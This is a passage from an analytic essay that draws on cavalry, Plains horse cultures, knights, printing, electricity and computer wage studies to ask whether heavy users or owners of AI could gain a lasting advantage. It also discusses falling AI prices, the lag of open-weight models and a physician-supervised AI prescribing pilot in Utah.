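- **Governance:** 11 signs of sophisticated government.

The researchers then tried to predict each measure from conditions a century earlier. They tested 17 possible causes, including farming, trade, irrigation, religion, class divisions and war, in more than 100,000 combinations. They also included each society's own earlier complexity, so they could test whether a possible cause predicted further change. This makes it less likely that they mistook an effect for a cause, though something they didn't measure could still have caused both the supposed cause and the change.

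A measure that combined iron weapons with cavalry had the strongest effect on all three outcomes. Productive farming and other military technology also mattered. In the fitted equation for scale, a society that gains both iron and cavalry becomes about twice as large within a century as it would otherwise have been (the equation adds 0.32 to the base-10 logarithm of its size, and 10^0.32 = 2.1). The effect grows over later centuries. Very large empires appeared in each major part of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did.

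Stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas were the first to fight on horseback, so large states probably didn't create cavalry. *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier study based on Seshat, also found that horse riding and ironworking predicted advances in military technology, while the size and sophistication of states played no major role.

But a complex society need not have a hereditary ruling class. An empire run by officials who passed examinations can have as many levels of hierarchy as one run by dukes. Turchin and colleagues included class divisions only as a possible cause of complexity, and found little evidence that they caused it. White, Andreski and Boix would predict that cavalry caused class divisions, but the study didn't test this.

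They think cavalry made societies larger by making war more intense, so that poorly organised societies lost to bigger and better-organised ones. If so, the main winners may have been the states that could find, feed and command thousands of riders. An individual horseman in such an army might have had little power of his own. AI could similarly strengthen the organisations that coordinate the most agents without giving much power to the employees who run those agents.

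### Horses on the Great Plains

The arrival of horses on the North American Great Plains allows a more direct test of whether a new tool creates social ranks, because the horses came from outside and travellers and traders recorded some of what happened next. *The Rise and Fall of Plains Indian Horse Cultures* (Hämäläinen, 2003) compares how different peoples used them.

Spanish colonists had most of the horses at first and tried to keep it that way. In the mid-eighteenth century, officials in New Mexico banned all trade in livestock with Indians. Within about 25 years, Comanche raiders had taken much of the colony's herd to their camps.

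By the early nineteenth century the average Comanche or Kiowa family owned about 35 horses and mules, five or six times as many as it needed for hunting and moving camp. But most families had only 10 to 20. A few men had dozens or even hundreds to spare, and they dominated the livestock trade. Men with few horses or none borrowed them for hunting and worked as herders in return.

Men with more horses usually ranked higher, but owning horses did not guarantee rank. A rich man gained wives, slaves, prestige and political support by giving away horses and trade goods. The most successful givers became leaders of their bands, and those who were also good diplomats could lead larger divisions. A man of middle rank might build up a large herd from his relatives' gifts and still not reach the top rank, because a leader was someone who gave gifts rather than received them.

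Horses were much scarcer on the northern Plains, where the winters killed many of them. Most peoples there averaged between one and five per household, and many families had none. This scarcity gave the few people with several horses more power over everyone else. Wealthy Blackfeet lent horses to poor hunters, took between half and all of the bison robes in return, and sold the surplus at trading posts. Their wives did most of the work of preparing the robes, and men often gave horses in exchange for a marriage, so an owner of many horses could also acquire more workers.

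Northern owners shared horses freely only with close relatives, so wealth and rank became hereditary. The Blackfeet called the sons of the very rich *minipoka*, "children of plenty". Hämäläinen contrasts this with the south, where, by one account, sharing customs kept horses moving between families and prevented such rigid ranks.

The Blackfoot case suggests that a valuable tool can create a hereditary elite within about a century. But owning a scarce tool and having access to buyers mattered more than using the tool. A poor hunter who borrowed a horse may have used it as skilfully as its owner would have, yet the owner took most of what the hunter produced. The closest modern equivalent would be an AI company that rented out agents for a large share of its customers' earnings, which it could do only if those customers had no cheaper supplier.

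Early adopters of the horse didn't keep their lead over other peoples. Apaches were skilled riders by the 1650s, but Comanches took up horses later, relied on them more completely, and by the early 1760s had driven nearly all Apaches from the southern Plains. The Lakotas didn't have enough horses to fight effectively on horseback until the 1780s, yet by 1850 they dominated the northern Plains.

Having the most horses didn't ensure lasting power either. The Comanches' huge herds competed with bison for grass and water, and by the 1830s the bison on the Texas Plains were seriously depleted. As food ran short, the Comanches could no longer recover from epidemics, and their population fell from about 20,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 5,000 in the 1860s. The Lakotas had about 20 horses per household, enough for hunting and war but not enough to ruin the grasslands. They and their allies were the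 last to be defeated by the United States, after winning major victories in 1868 and 1876.

### How knights lost their advantage

European knights lost their military advantage to weapons that commoners could afford. In 1139 Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow, except against infidels, but nobody could enforce the ban, according to White's *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (1974). Edward I of England learned to respect the longbow while fighting the Welsh in the late thirteenth century, and it made English armies almost invincible for much of the next 150 years. In 1302 Flemish townsmen with pikes and clubs defeated French knights at Courtrai. Swiss pikemen beat the Duke of Burgundy's army twice in 1476. A pike is only a long spear, but a horse won't easily charge into a dense block of them, and pikemen needed drill and cohesion more than money.

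The longbow was cheap too, but an archer needed years of practice. In 1365 Edward III ordered his sheriffs to suppress football, handball, cockfighting and other "vain games" so that men would spend their Sundays and holidays shooting. Later kings tried similar measures, but archery still declined. Elizabeth I's army replaced the longbow with the musket in 1595. White thinks the longbow was still technically the better weapon, but soldiers with less training could use a musket reasonably well. An easy tool may therefore displace a difficult one before it is as good, so people whose advantage rests on years of practice with AI could lose that advantage when easier tools arrive.

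The cost of keeping a knight had also been falling. By the thirteenth century, crop yields had risen so much that two farm workers could produce enough surplus grain to feed one warhorse, a task that had once taken about nine. The aristocracy survived both this fall in cost and the arrival of pikes and muskets. French nobles kept their tax privileges until 1789, almost four centuries after English archers helped defeat them at Agincourt. They had long since used their military position to gain land, legal privileges and public offices, which their children could inherit regardless of their skill in battle.

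A ruling class can outlast the technology that helped it gain power. How long heavy users or owners of AI stay ahead may matter less than whether they turn their lead into something that lasts, such as land, patents or favourable laws won through lobbying.

### When a tool can produce a ruling class

These cases suggest that a tool is most likely to help a minority become a ruling class if most people can't afford it, using it takes long training, families can pass it on, it lets its users directly force others to obey, and nobody has a cheap way to counter it. Goody's gun states and the Blackfoot horse-lenders suggest another condition, that the users own the tool.

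| Condition | Knight's horse and armour | AI subscription | Large-scale computing | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can't afford it | Yes, about 20 oxen | No, from $20 a month | Yes, billions of dollars | No for a small drone, yes for an automated army |
| Takes long training | Yes, from childhood | No, though practice helps | Yes, but owners can hire experts | Less as the weapons need less guidance |
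| Families can pass it on | Yes, along with land | No, only the money earned with it | Yes, as company shares | Only if a family controls the state or a private force |
| Users can force others to obey | Yes | No, apart from crimes such as hacking | Not without police or weapons | Yes |
| No cheap counter | For a time | No, rivals can subscribe too | Partly, because open-weight models weaken the owners' hold | Unclear, because opponents can use cheap drones and jamming |
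| Users own it | Yes | No | Yes, if they own the data centres | Usually the state does |

An AI subscription meets almost none of these conditions. It could still make someone rich, as the start-up experiments suggest, but it is much more like a good pen than a warhorse. A parent could teach her children to use AI well, but other children could learn the same methods from a free video.

Large-scale computing resembles the knight's land more than his horse. It is expensive, its owners can leave it to their children, and it can support a workforce of AI agents as a manor supported a knight. But owning a data centre doesn't give a company the power to use force, which remains with the government of the country where it stands. A company that defied that government would find it hard to defend its power supply, whereas a medieval lord could often resist his king from inside a castle.

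Autonomous weapons are the only kind of AI in the table that can replace the knight on the battlefield. Cheap ones could have the opposite political effect to cavalry, since small groups can afford them. Using autonomous weapons in large numbers is expensive because a government also needs infrastructure such as factories, satellites, surveillance and computing. Power like the medieval aristocracy's would be most likely if the same few people owned the computing, commanded the weapons and didn't need many others to run either.

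### Military history applied to AI

Some writers already use the history of knights to predict the politics of AI. *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the US Army major Bradley Craycraft, compares aircraft carriers and stealth jets to the French nobility at Agincourt. Both are superb, extremely expensive and hard to replace. In this comparison, the longbow's modern counterpart is a $3,000 drone that can disable a tank.

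Craycraft thinks the political effects will differ. Like von Knebel, he believes rulers gave ordinary people rights in return for serving in mass armies, and that autonomous weapons could undo this bargain. He adds that voters have less reason to pay attention to their government's wars if no citizens risk their lives in them.

The medieval half of this comparison is oversimplified. Most of the French men-at-arms at Agincourt fought on foot, and victory didn't bring English commoners political power. In 1430, 15 years later, Parliament restricted voting in county elections to people with freehold land worth at least 40 shillings a year. Musketeers filled the armies of absolute monarchs for centuries before most European men could vote. Being useful in war gives people something to bargain with, but to gain political power they also need to organise and be hard for rulers to replace.

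The modern half of Craycraft's argument doesn't depend on soldiers having gained rights quickly or reliably, because drones can't demand rights at all. Autonomous weapons could push Andreski's participation ratio close to zero, though engineers, miners and factory workers would keep some leverage as long as the weapons depended on them.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an online forum, makes a similar argument about power within a country. It suggests that armoured horsemen favoured autocracy, and that gunpowder helped democracy spread by shifting the advantage to large numbers of ordinary men. Robots that replaced those men could reverse the shift.

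One reader of the essay pointed out that longbows, pikes and guns had convincingly challenged cavalry by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Two others argued that democracy depends less on the number of soldiers than on how skilled and hard to replace they are. Athens relied on well-trained heavy infantry and on the rowers of its warships, and both groups could vote. If this is right, the skilled drone pilots of the 2020s might have some political leverage, but they will lose it as drones become able to fly without them.

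Another reader thought robots would make less difference, because the hard part of ruling is persuading people to accept the government. A hostile population can sabotage mines, power lines and factories faster than robots can guard them. This reader made an exception for rulers willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants, and someone else in the discussion suggested that the disagreement might depend on how willing rulers would be to do this.

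The conquest of the Plains shows why that exception matters. The United States wanted the land but had little use for the labour of the people who lived on it, and its army didn't try to win their consent. The army slaughtered captured horses, attacked in winter, and protected and supplied the hunters who exterminated the bison, until the Comanches and their neighbours could no longer feed or defend themselves. Rulers who got their income from automated mines and factories might need their own citizens just as little. They would still need enough willing people, or enough machines, to carry out such a campaign.

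## Printing, electricity and computers: how past gaps in use closed or lasted

Printing presses, electric motors and computers are tools of production, so their owners have to sell something, whereas a knight could use his horse to take a farmer's grain. Rivals can copy how the owners make what they sell. If copying always closed gaps quickly, the fourth step of the strong claim, that the lead lasts, would fail. Over the past two centuries, gaps in who has a technology have closed much faster than gaps in how much people use it.

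### Fast arrival, unequal use

The best long-run evidence comes from comparing countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied how 25 technologies, from the spinning mule of 1779 to the internet, spread across 139 countries. They measured the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They also measured the intensity of use, which is how much of the technology the country then uses, such as the number of computers or the tonnes of steel made in a certain kind of furnace. Richer countries buy more of nearly everything, so they removed the effect of income before comparing intensity.

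They estimated both quantities from the curve of a technology's use over time, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. A country that starts late follows the same curve some years behind, while a country that uses the technology less follows a lower one. The method assumes that the curve bends the same way everywhere, and the data didn't contradict this for 94 per cent of country-technology pairs.

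The delay before countries adopted new technologies shrank everywhere, and fastest outside the West, but the West's lead in how intensively it used them grew. We calculated these typical values from Comin and Mestieri's trend lines.

| | Technology invented in 1820 | Technology invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Adoption lag elsewhere | 79 years | 14 years |
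| Intensity of use elsewhere, as a share of the Western level | 55% | 24% |

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times as high as elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times as high in 2000. Comin and Mestieri reproduced about 75 per cent of this widening with a growth model in which countries differed only in how late they adopted technologies and how intensively they used them. Late adoption explained half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, but differences in intensity of use caused the divergence in the twentieth. If the intensity gap had stayed at its pre-industrial level, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

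This is the best historical support for the idea that intensity of use matters more than adoption. But the 75 per cent comes from a simulation, and it fell to 67 per cent when Comin and Mestieri let demand for technology rise more than in proportion to income. They also don't know why intensity diverged. Bad roads or scarce credit could hold down both a country's use of technology and its income. If so, encouraging people to use more technology wouldn't be enough to make them rich.

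The growing gap may be consistent with earlier evidence that countries catch up in their use of individual technologies. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by 4 per cent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence has been three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. But a country can close part of the gap in every technology and still settle at a lower level of use, and by then a newer technology may have opened another gap. Similarly, a person who always moves first to the next AI tool could stay ahead even if everyone else eventually learned each one.

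There are some signs that digital technology has reversed the trend. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found that developing economies were closing the intensity gap for those invented after 1990, a group made up only of 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. For 4G, their average intensity was 135 per cent of the level in advanced economies, but the network data include everyone who lives within range, even those who can't afford a phone. For mobile phones themselves and for the internet, average intensity was still below 45 per cent of that level.

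Gaps between colleagues probably close sooner than these, because a country can't easily import another country's schools, banks and power grid.

### Electricity waited for new factories

Gaps in use can also stay small for decades because nobody yet knows how to use the technology well. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly American factories adopted electric power after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical power, and it took roughly another two decades for them to supply half.

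A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines, so managers arranged the machines around the shafts, often on several floors. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

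The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so they could have a single storey and a lighter roof, with machines arranged in the order the work passed through them. One machine could stop for repairs while the others kept running. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration, statistically, to the growth in electric motors.

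Who gained from electricity depended on more than who adopted it first. A manufacturer with a sound steam-powered building had good reason to wait, because rebuilding it would have cost more than it saved. The industries that first built factories designed for electric power, including tobacco, metal goods and electrical machinery, were growing fast and needed new factories anyway. David's evidence covers whole industries, so it doesn't show how many individual early adopters kept their lead.

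A company that spent heavily in 2024 on fitting chatbots into its old approval process may resemble a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor but kept its old layout. A competitor that started in 2026 could design the process around agents without first spending money on chatbots. But the earlier company may have learned things that help it redesign faster, such as which of its records are unreliable and which decisions its staff shouldn't delegate.

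### Printing and the literate minority

Printing is a closer parallel to chatbots than electricity is, because it made knowledge cheap to obtain. Before Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450, scribes copied books by hand and few people could read them. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimates that Western Europe produced about 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts it had produced in the fourteenth century.

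Early adoption of printing gave some cities a long-lasting lead. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with a press before 1500 grew about 60 per cent faster over the next century than similar cities without one. They hadn't been growing faster beforehand. Dittmar also used distance from Mainz to test whether printers had chosen cities that were already likely to grow. Printers spread outwards from Mainz, so a nearby city was more likely to get an early press whatever its prospects.

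Cities with printing presses had an advantage partly because books were heavy and expensive to transport. Books were cheaper in these cities than in neighbouring ones, which attracted the scholars, merchants and craftsmen who used them. This advantage would be much weaker for AI, which anyone with an internet connection can use at the same price.

People who could already read lost their advantage slowly, as others learned. David Cressy estimated in *Literacy and the Social Order* (1980) how many people in England could sign their names.

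| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1500 | 10% | 1% |
| 1640s | 30% | 10% |
| Mid-eighteenth century | 60% | 40% |

Signatures are a rough measure of literacy, because many people learned to read without learning to write. Still, most English men probably couldn't write until about two centuries after printing arrived. People needed schooling before cheap books were much use to them.

Literacy came with a legal privilege in medieval England. A man convicted of a serious crime could often escape hanging by reading a passage from the Bible, because the courts took reading as proof that he was a clergyman. In 1489, as more laymen learned to read, Parliament limited them to using the privilege once and had those who used it branded on the thumb. It abolished the reading test in 1706, when literacy had become too common to justify special treatment.

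Owning a press didn't make printers a ruling class. Gutenberg lost much of his equipment in 1455 to Johann Fust, who had lent him the money for it. Many others learned the trade, and competition among them kept books cheap. Printing therefore spread literacy over several centuries, but the cities that adopted it early kept an economic lead for at least a century.

### Did computers raise pay, or did well-paid people get computers?

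Computers offer the best test of whether individual users keep what they gain from a new technology. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used American surveys in which the share of workers who used a computer at work rose from 24.6 per cent in 1984 to 37.4 per cent in 1989. That year, computer users earned 38.4 per cent more per hour than other workers. The difference shrank as he compared more similar workers.

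| What the compared workers have in common | Extra pay of computer users in 1989 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and similar traits | 20.6% |
| The same traits and one of 9 broad occupations | 17.6% |
| The same traits and a narrower occupation | 13.9% |
| The same traits, a narrower occupation and the same industry | 11.4% |

Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. One of his reasons was that the premium rose slightly between 1984 and 1989. If employers had merely given the first computers to their best workers, the premium should have fallen as less able workers got them too.

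*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1996) applied the same method to three German surveys, each with slightly under 30,000 respondents. Workers who used computers earned 11 to 17 per cent more than those who didn't, a premium similar to the American one. But the surveys also covered other tools. Workers who used a pen or pencil earned 11 to 13 per cent more than those who didn't, and the premium was 12 to 14 per cent for using a telephone and about 10 per cent for working while sitting. Users of hand tools such as hammers earned about 10 per cent less.

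Workers who used pencils earned 11 per cent more, but giving a bricklayer a pencil wouldn't raise his pay by that much. People who used pencils, telephones and chairs at work tended to have office jobs, which paid better for other reasons, and the same could have been true of people who used computers. DiNardo and Pischke thought that an analyst who was mistakenly given the data on pencils instead of computers couldn't have noticed the error from the wage results. The pencil premium shrank but didn't disappear when they compared people in the same detailed occupation, or when they accounted for school grades and the father's occupation.

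They also answered Krueger's argument about the rising premium. Specialists had used the early mainframes, while the personal computers of the 1980s went to managers and other highly paid staff. The premium could have risen because computers spread to better-paid workers and because American employers were paying more for skills of every kind.

Studies that followed the same workers over time gave mixed results. DiNardo and Pischke cite French research in which computer users earned 7 per cent more than others, but their pay rose by less than 1 per cent when they started using a computer. In a British study that also followed workers over time, about two thirds of computer users' pay premium remained. The British workers were all the same age, though, so the result might reflect skilled people's faster pay growth early in their careers.

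The 1979 German survey also asked who knew how to use a computer. About two thirds of those who knew how didn't use one at work, yet they too earned about 14 per cent more than people without the skill. Employers may have been rewarding the ambition or curiosity that led them to learn about computers so early. Enthusiastic early users of AI agents may have similar qualities.

The pencil result doesn't prove that the whole computer premium was a selection effect. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) repeated the comparison with the German survey of 1998/99. The pencil premium had disappeared, but the computer premium was still about 15 per cent. Spitz-Oener found that computer users had moved towards analysing information and dealing with people, and suggested that employers paid them more for this work. But the pencil premium might also have disappeared because well-paid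 staff now did most of their writing on a keyboard.

### What pencils teach about the pay of AI users

Comparisons between AI users and other workers have the same weakness. AEI's *Who Benefits from AI?* cites an Anthropic analysis in which workers in the occupations most exposed to AI earn 47 per cent more on average than those in the least exposed. Anthropic measured exposure by combining estimates of what AI could do in each occupation with data on what people use it for. Graduate degree holders make up 17 per cent of the most exposed group but 4.5 per cent of the unexposed, so we would expect a large pay gap even without AI.

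Changes in pay are more informative, and they suggest the opposite. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) found in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* that pay fell by 4.9 per cent in highly exposed jobs relative to jobs with little exposure. Starting wages fell by nearly 11 per cent. The most exposed workers can therefore still earn more than others even as AI reduces their advantage. This study doesn't separate heavy users from light ones either, so heavy users may have done better than colleagues in the same jobs.

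The Danish study *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* comes closer to testing the strong claim. It combines surveys of chatbot use with official records of earnings and hours, and compares how they changed over time. Two years after adoption, any average effect on earnings was no larger than 2 per cent. The result was the same for intensive users, early adopters and workers who reported large benefits. This is strong evidence that heavy chatbot use didn't quickly raise pay in Denmark, but we can infer little from it about people who now run several agents at once.

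Studies of AI users' pay would be more convincing if researchers also asked the same workers about something that is common in good jobs but doesn't raise pay, such as having a company email address. If workers with a company address earned the same premium as AI users, the pay gap between AI users and other workers wouldn't be evidence that AI had helped.

Computers could have changed wages without rewarding the people who used them. A lawyer whose secretary types contracts twice as fast on a computer may take on more clients and earn more without using the computer herself. NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* attributes as much as 30 to 50 per cent of the extra growth in demand for more skilled workers since 1970 to the spread of computers. *Computers and the Wage Structure* disputes that computers were the main cause of rising inequality, because most of the increase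 after 1979 came in the early 1980s, before most workers had one. If AI works like the secretary's computer, the people who gain may be those with clients, expertise or authority, regardless of who types the prompts.

### Computers and superstar firms

The evidence for a lasting advantage is stronger for companies than for individual computer users. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) measured the share of an industry's sales that went to its four largest firms. Between 1982 and 2012, the average share rose from 38 to 43 per cent in American manufacturing, from 24 to 35 per cent in finance, and from about 15 to 30 per cent in retail.

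Labour's share of income fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. This happened mainly because sales moved to firms that spent a smaller share of their revenue on wages, not because the typical firm cut its wage share. A worker could therefore work for a very successful company with excellent software while its shareholders received most of the extra income.

Autor and his co-authors found that concentration rose more in industries with faster technical progress. Computers could explain this, but so could globalisation or weak competition policy, and the study didn't measure computer use directly. James Bessen tested the link between computers and concentration more directly in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (2020), and found that industries became more concentrated where firms employed many of their own software developers. A supermarket chain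 with thousands of shops can spread the cost of building its own system for predicting demand more widely than a single shop can.

Ordinary office software was different, because every firm could buy the same spreadsheet. A standard AI subscription is like the spreadsheet, so heavy use of it is easy to copy. A set of agents built around a company's own data and customers is more like the supermarket's system and could support a lasting lead, although the figures on concentration don't show whether the same four firms stayed at the top for all 30 years.

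### Is AI spreading faster?

AI has reached people faster than computers did. The share of American employees who used AI at work rose from 20 to 40 per cent in two years, or 10 percentage points a year (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*). In Krueger's surveys, the share who used computers at work rose by about 2.6 points a year over a similar range. This comparison overstates the difference, because the AI figures include people who use it only a few times a year.

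Personal computers reached most American homes about 20 years after their mass-market launch in 1981. Electricity reached farms more than 30 years after it reached cities. AI spread faster partly because it needed neither new wires nor a new machine in each home. Someone with a phone could start using ChatGPT the day it came out. Fink and colleagues report that the American share of worldwide traffic to such tools fell from over 70 per cent at launch to about 25 per cent within a month.

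By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, though adoption was still very uneven between regions, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But earlier technologies give little reason to think that fast arrival leads to equal use. The averages below, from Comin and Mestieri's estimates, include Western countries, so they are higher than the trend values for the rest of the world.

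| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning mule | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The internet reached countries almost eight times as fast as electricity did, yet the average country used each about half as intensively as the West. AI could spread the same way, with almost everyone using a chatbot but only a minority handing most of their work to agents.

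### Agents could help laggards or leaders

AI differs from the earlier technologies because it can help people learn to use it. An agent can explain itself in plain language, examine a firm's old software and write a replacement. A book can't teach someone to read if they don't know any letters, and an electric motor can't redesign a factory. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might speed up its own spread by working out how to use new technology in unfamiliar settings, as skilled workers did in the past. In the catch-up model, this would raise the rate at which laggards copy best practice.

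Agents still need information about the business they work for. Appel and colleagues think that some firms will have to modernise their data and reorganise before AI can do complex work for them, and that this could be expensive. If only a long-serving manager knows a firm's pricing rules, an agent can't look them up. Agents could help interview the manager and write the rules down, but a competitor with good records could already be using its agents to win customers.

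Data on how people use Claude also fit both possibilities. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task with little further discussion rose from 27 to 39 per cent. Appel and colleagues suggest that the models may have become better at these tasks or that users may have learned to delegate. Newcomers benefit from better models immediately, but they still have to learn to delegate.

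Faster progress also means that each month of delay leaves late adopters further behind. If best practice improves by 2 per cent a year, someone 40 years behind produces a little less than half as much as the leaders. If it doubles every year, a delay of 14 months has the same effect. Late adopters of AI could therefore start far sooner than late adopters of electricity did and still be just as far behind in output. This would not follow if, as Piper's argument implies, most of the progress requires no new learning.

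## Law, prices and access: what narrows the gap and what fixes it in place

People who expect the gap between heavy and light users to stay small often count on falling prices and regulation. The price of any given level of AI capability has fallen very fast, but heavy users have also found more expensive ways to use AI. Laws can restrain heavy users, but they can also prevent everyone else from using the strongest models.

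### Falling prices and rising bills

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 next year.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall partly because they counted how many tokens each model used. A newer model may cost less per token but produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Token prices within each class of model fall more slowly still. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, though customers in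 each class also get better models over time.

Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to run. The cost of running a leading model on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models grew and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held spending constant, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast. Someone on a fixed budget therefore missed much of the progress in science, but less of it in mathematics and programming.

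Bills for agents have risen too. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Manage costs effectively* listed the average cost of Claude Code, its programming agent, as $6 per developer per day. By 2026 Anthropic put the average at about $13 for each day a developer used it, or $150 to $250 a month.

Suppose a firm runs ten agents on 250 days a year, and each agent reads 20 million tokens and writes 1 million tokens a day. Agents reread much of the same material at every step, and AI companies charge far less for repeated text. If 90 per cent of the reading is repeated, the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give this daily cost for one agent:

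- $3.60 for repeated text (18 million tokens at $0.20 per million)
- $16 for new text (2 million tokens at $8 per million)
- $40 for writing (1 million tokens at $40 per million)

That is about $60 a day for each agent, or $149,000 a year for all ten. The same number of tokens would cost about $2,200 a year with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model on OpenAI's price list for large businesses.

The subscription prices below come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and another of its help pages, and from IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025, updated December 2026).

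| User | Price in late 2026 | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user on a free plan | $0 | $0 |
| Subscriber to ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro | $20 a month | $240 |
| Subscriber to the most expensive ChatGPT Pro plan | $500 a month | $6,000 |
| Average company developer using Claude Code | $150–250 a month | $1,800–3,000 |
| Firm running ten agents on GPT-6 Luna | $0.88 per agent per day | $2,200 |
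| Firm running ten agents on Fable 5.2 | $60 per agent per day | $149,000 |

A cheap plan also limits which models people can use. Anthropic doesn't offer Fable on its free plan, and $20 subscribers have to buy extra credits to use it. The $100 and $200 plans include Fable for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance.

Some firms spend far more than any individual plan costs. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* uses payments recorded by the company, which sells spending software to businesses. In August 2026 the top 1 per cent of firms spent $7,205 per employee on AI, a rate of about $86,000 a year. According to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*, the median firm spent $11.95 per employee in July, a rate of $143 a year. Some of the top firms probably sell products built on AI, so part of their spending would pay for use by customers rather than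 employees.

If prices kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, AI that costs $86,000 today would cost no more than a $240 subscription in about 2.6 to 3.7 years. Ordinary subscribers could afford what only the heaviest users can afford now, but those users would probably be paying for something better by then.

The heaviest users don't always seem to need the best model. Ramp's customers paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in September 2026, down 41 per cent from $1.15 in March. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the fall partly to price cuts by AI companies and partly to customers switching to cheaper models. Some employers now steer staff away from the most expensive models by default. Spending per employee at the top 1 per cent of firms also fell by almost 10 per cent in August, although many engineers take holidays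 then and Ramp often revises these figures.

If mid-priced models are good enough for most work, people who can't afford the best ones lose less. Consumers already seem to get much more value from AI than they pay for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimated the annual difference at $172 billion in the United States by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

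Users of open-weight models don't have to pay a leading AI company's prices or worry that it will cut them off. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Later estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a visual reasoning test using photos of IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity.

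The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months when the questions were public and 8 to 10 months when they were private. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, so the longer lag may be closer to what users would notice in their own work.

A constant lag resembles the fixed delay that Nelson and Phelps considered in the spread of technology. If better models doubled users' output every year, someone using the best closed model would produce 26 per cent more than someone four months behind, and 78 per cent more than someone ten months behind. Either lead could decide a close contest, but neither would grow unless the lag grew or progress sped up.

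Few American businesses use open-weight models, despite the low prices. Ramp puts the share at 3.6 per cent of its customers, and thinks the true figure is probably lower because its method counts some businesses that use only closed models. But open-weight models may still keep prices down, even for customers who never switch to them, because those customers could. In September OpenAI's finance chief said GPT-5.6 Luna cost 80 per cent less than at its launch and was now cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, Roytburg reported.

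### Utah's limits on an AI that prescribes

Some laws limit what a heavy user can do, however much computing she can afford. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, explains the limits. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to their skin, and physicians check its work in three stages:

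1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If each check took five minutes, the first stage would need about 8 hours of a physician's time and the second about 33. If the weekly sample were 20 cases, the third stage would need less than two hours a week, whether the AI treated 100 patients or 10,000 in that time. Utah's rules therefore limit the kinds of treatment Nolla can offer much more than the number of patients it can eventually treat.

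They also reduce the advantage of having a better model. An AI that could choose well among a thousand drugs would still have to pick from the same short list. If Utah approved a competitor on the same terms, and that company treated 50 patients a week, it could complete the first two stages in ten weeks. Nolla's lead may depend more on how long the state takes to approve a second company than on Nolla's technology.

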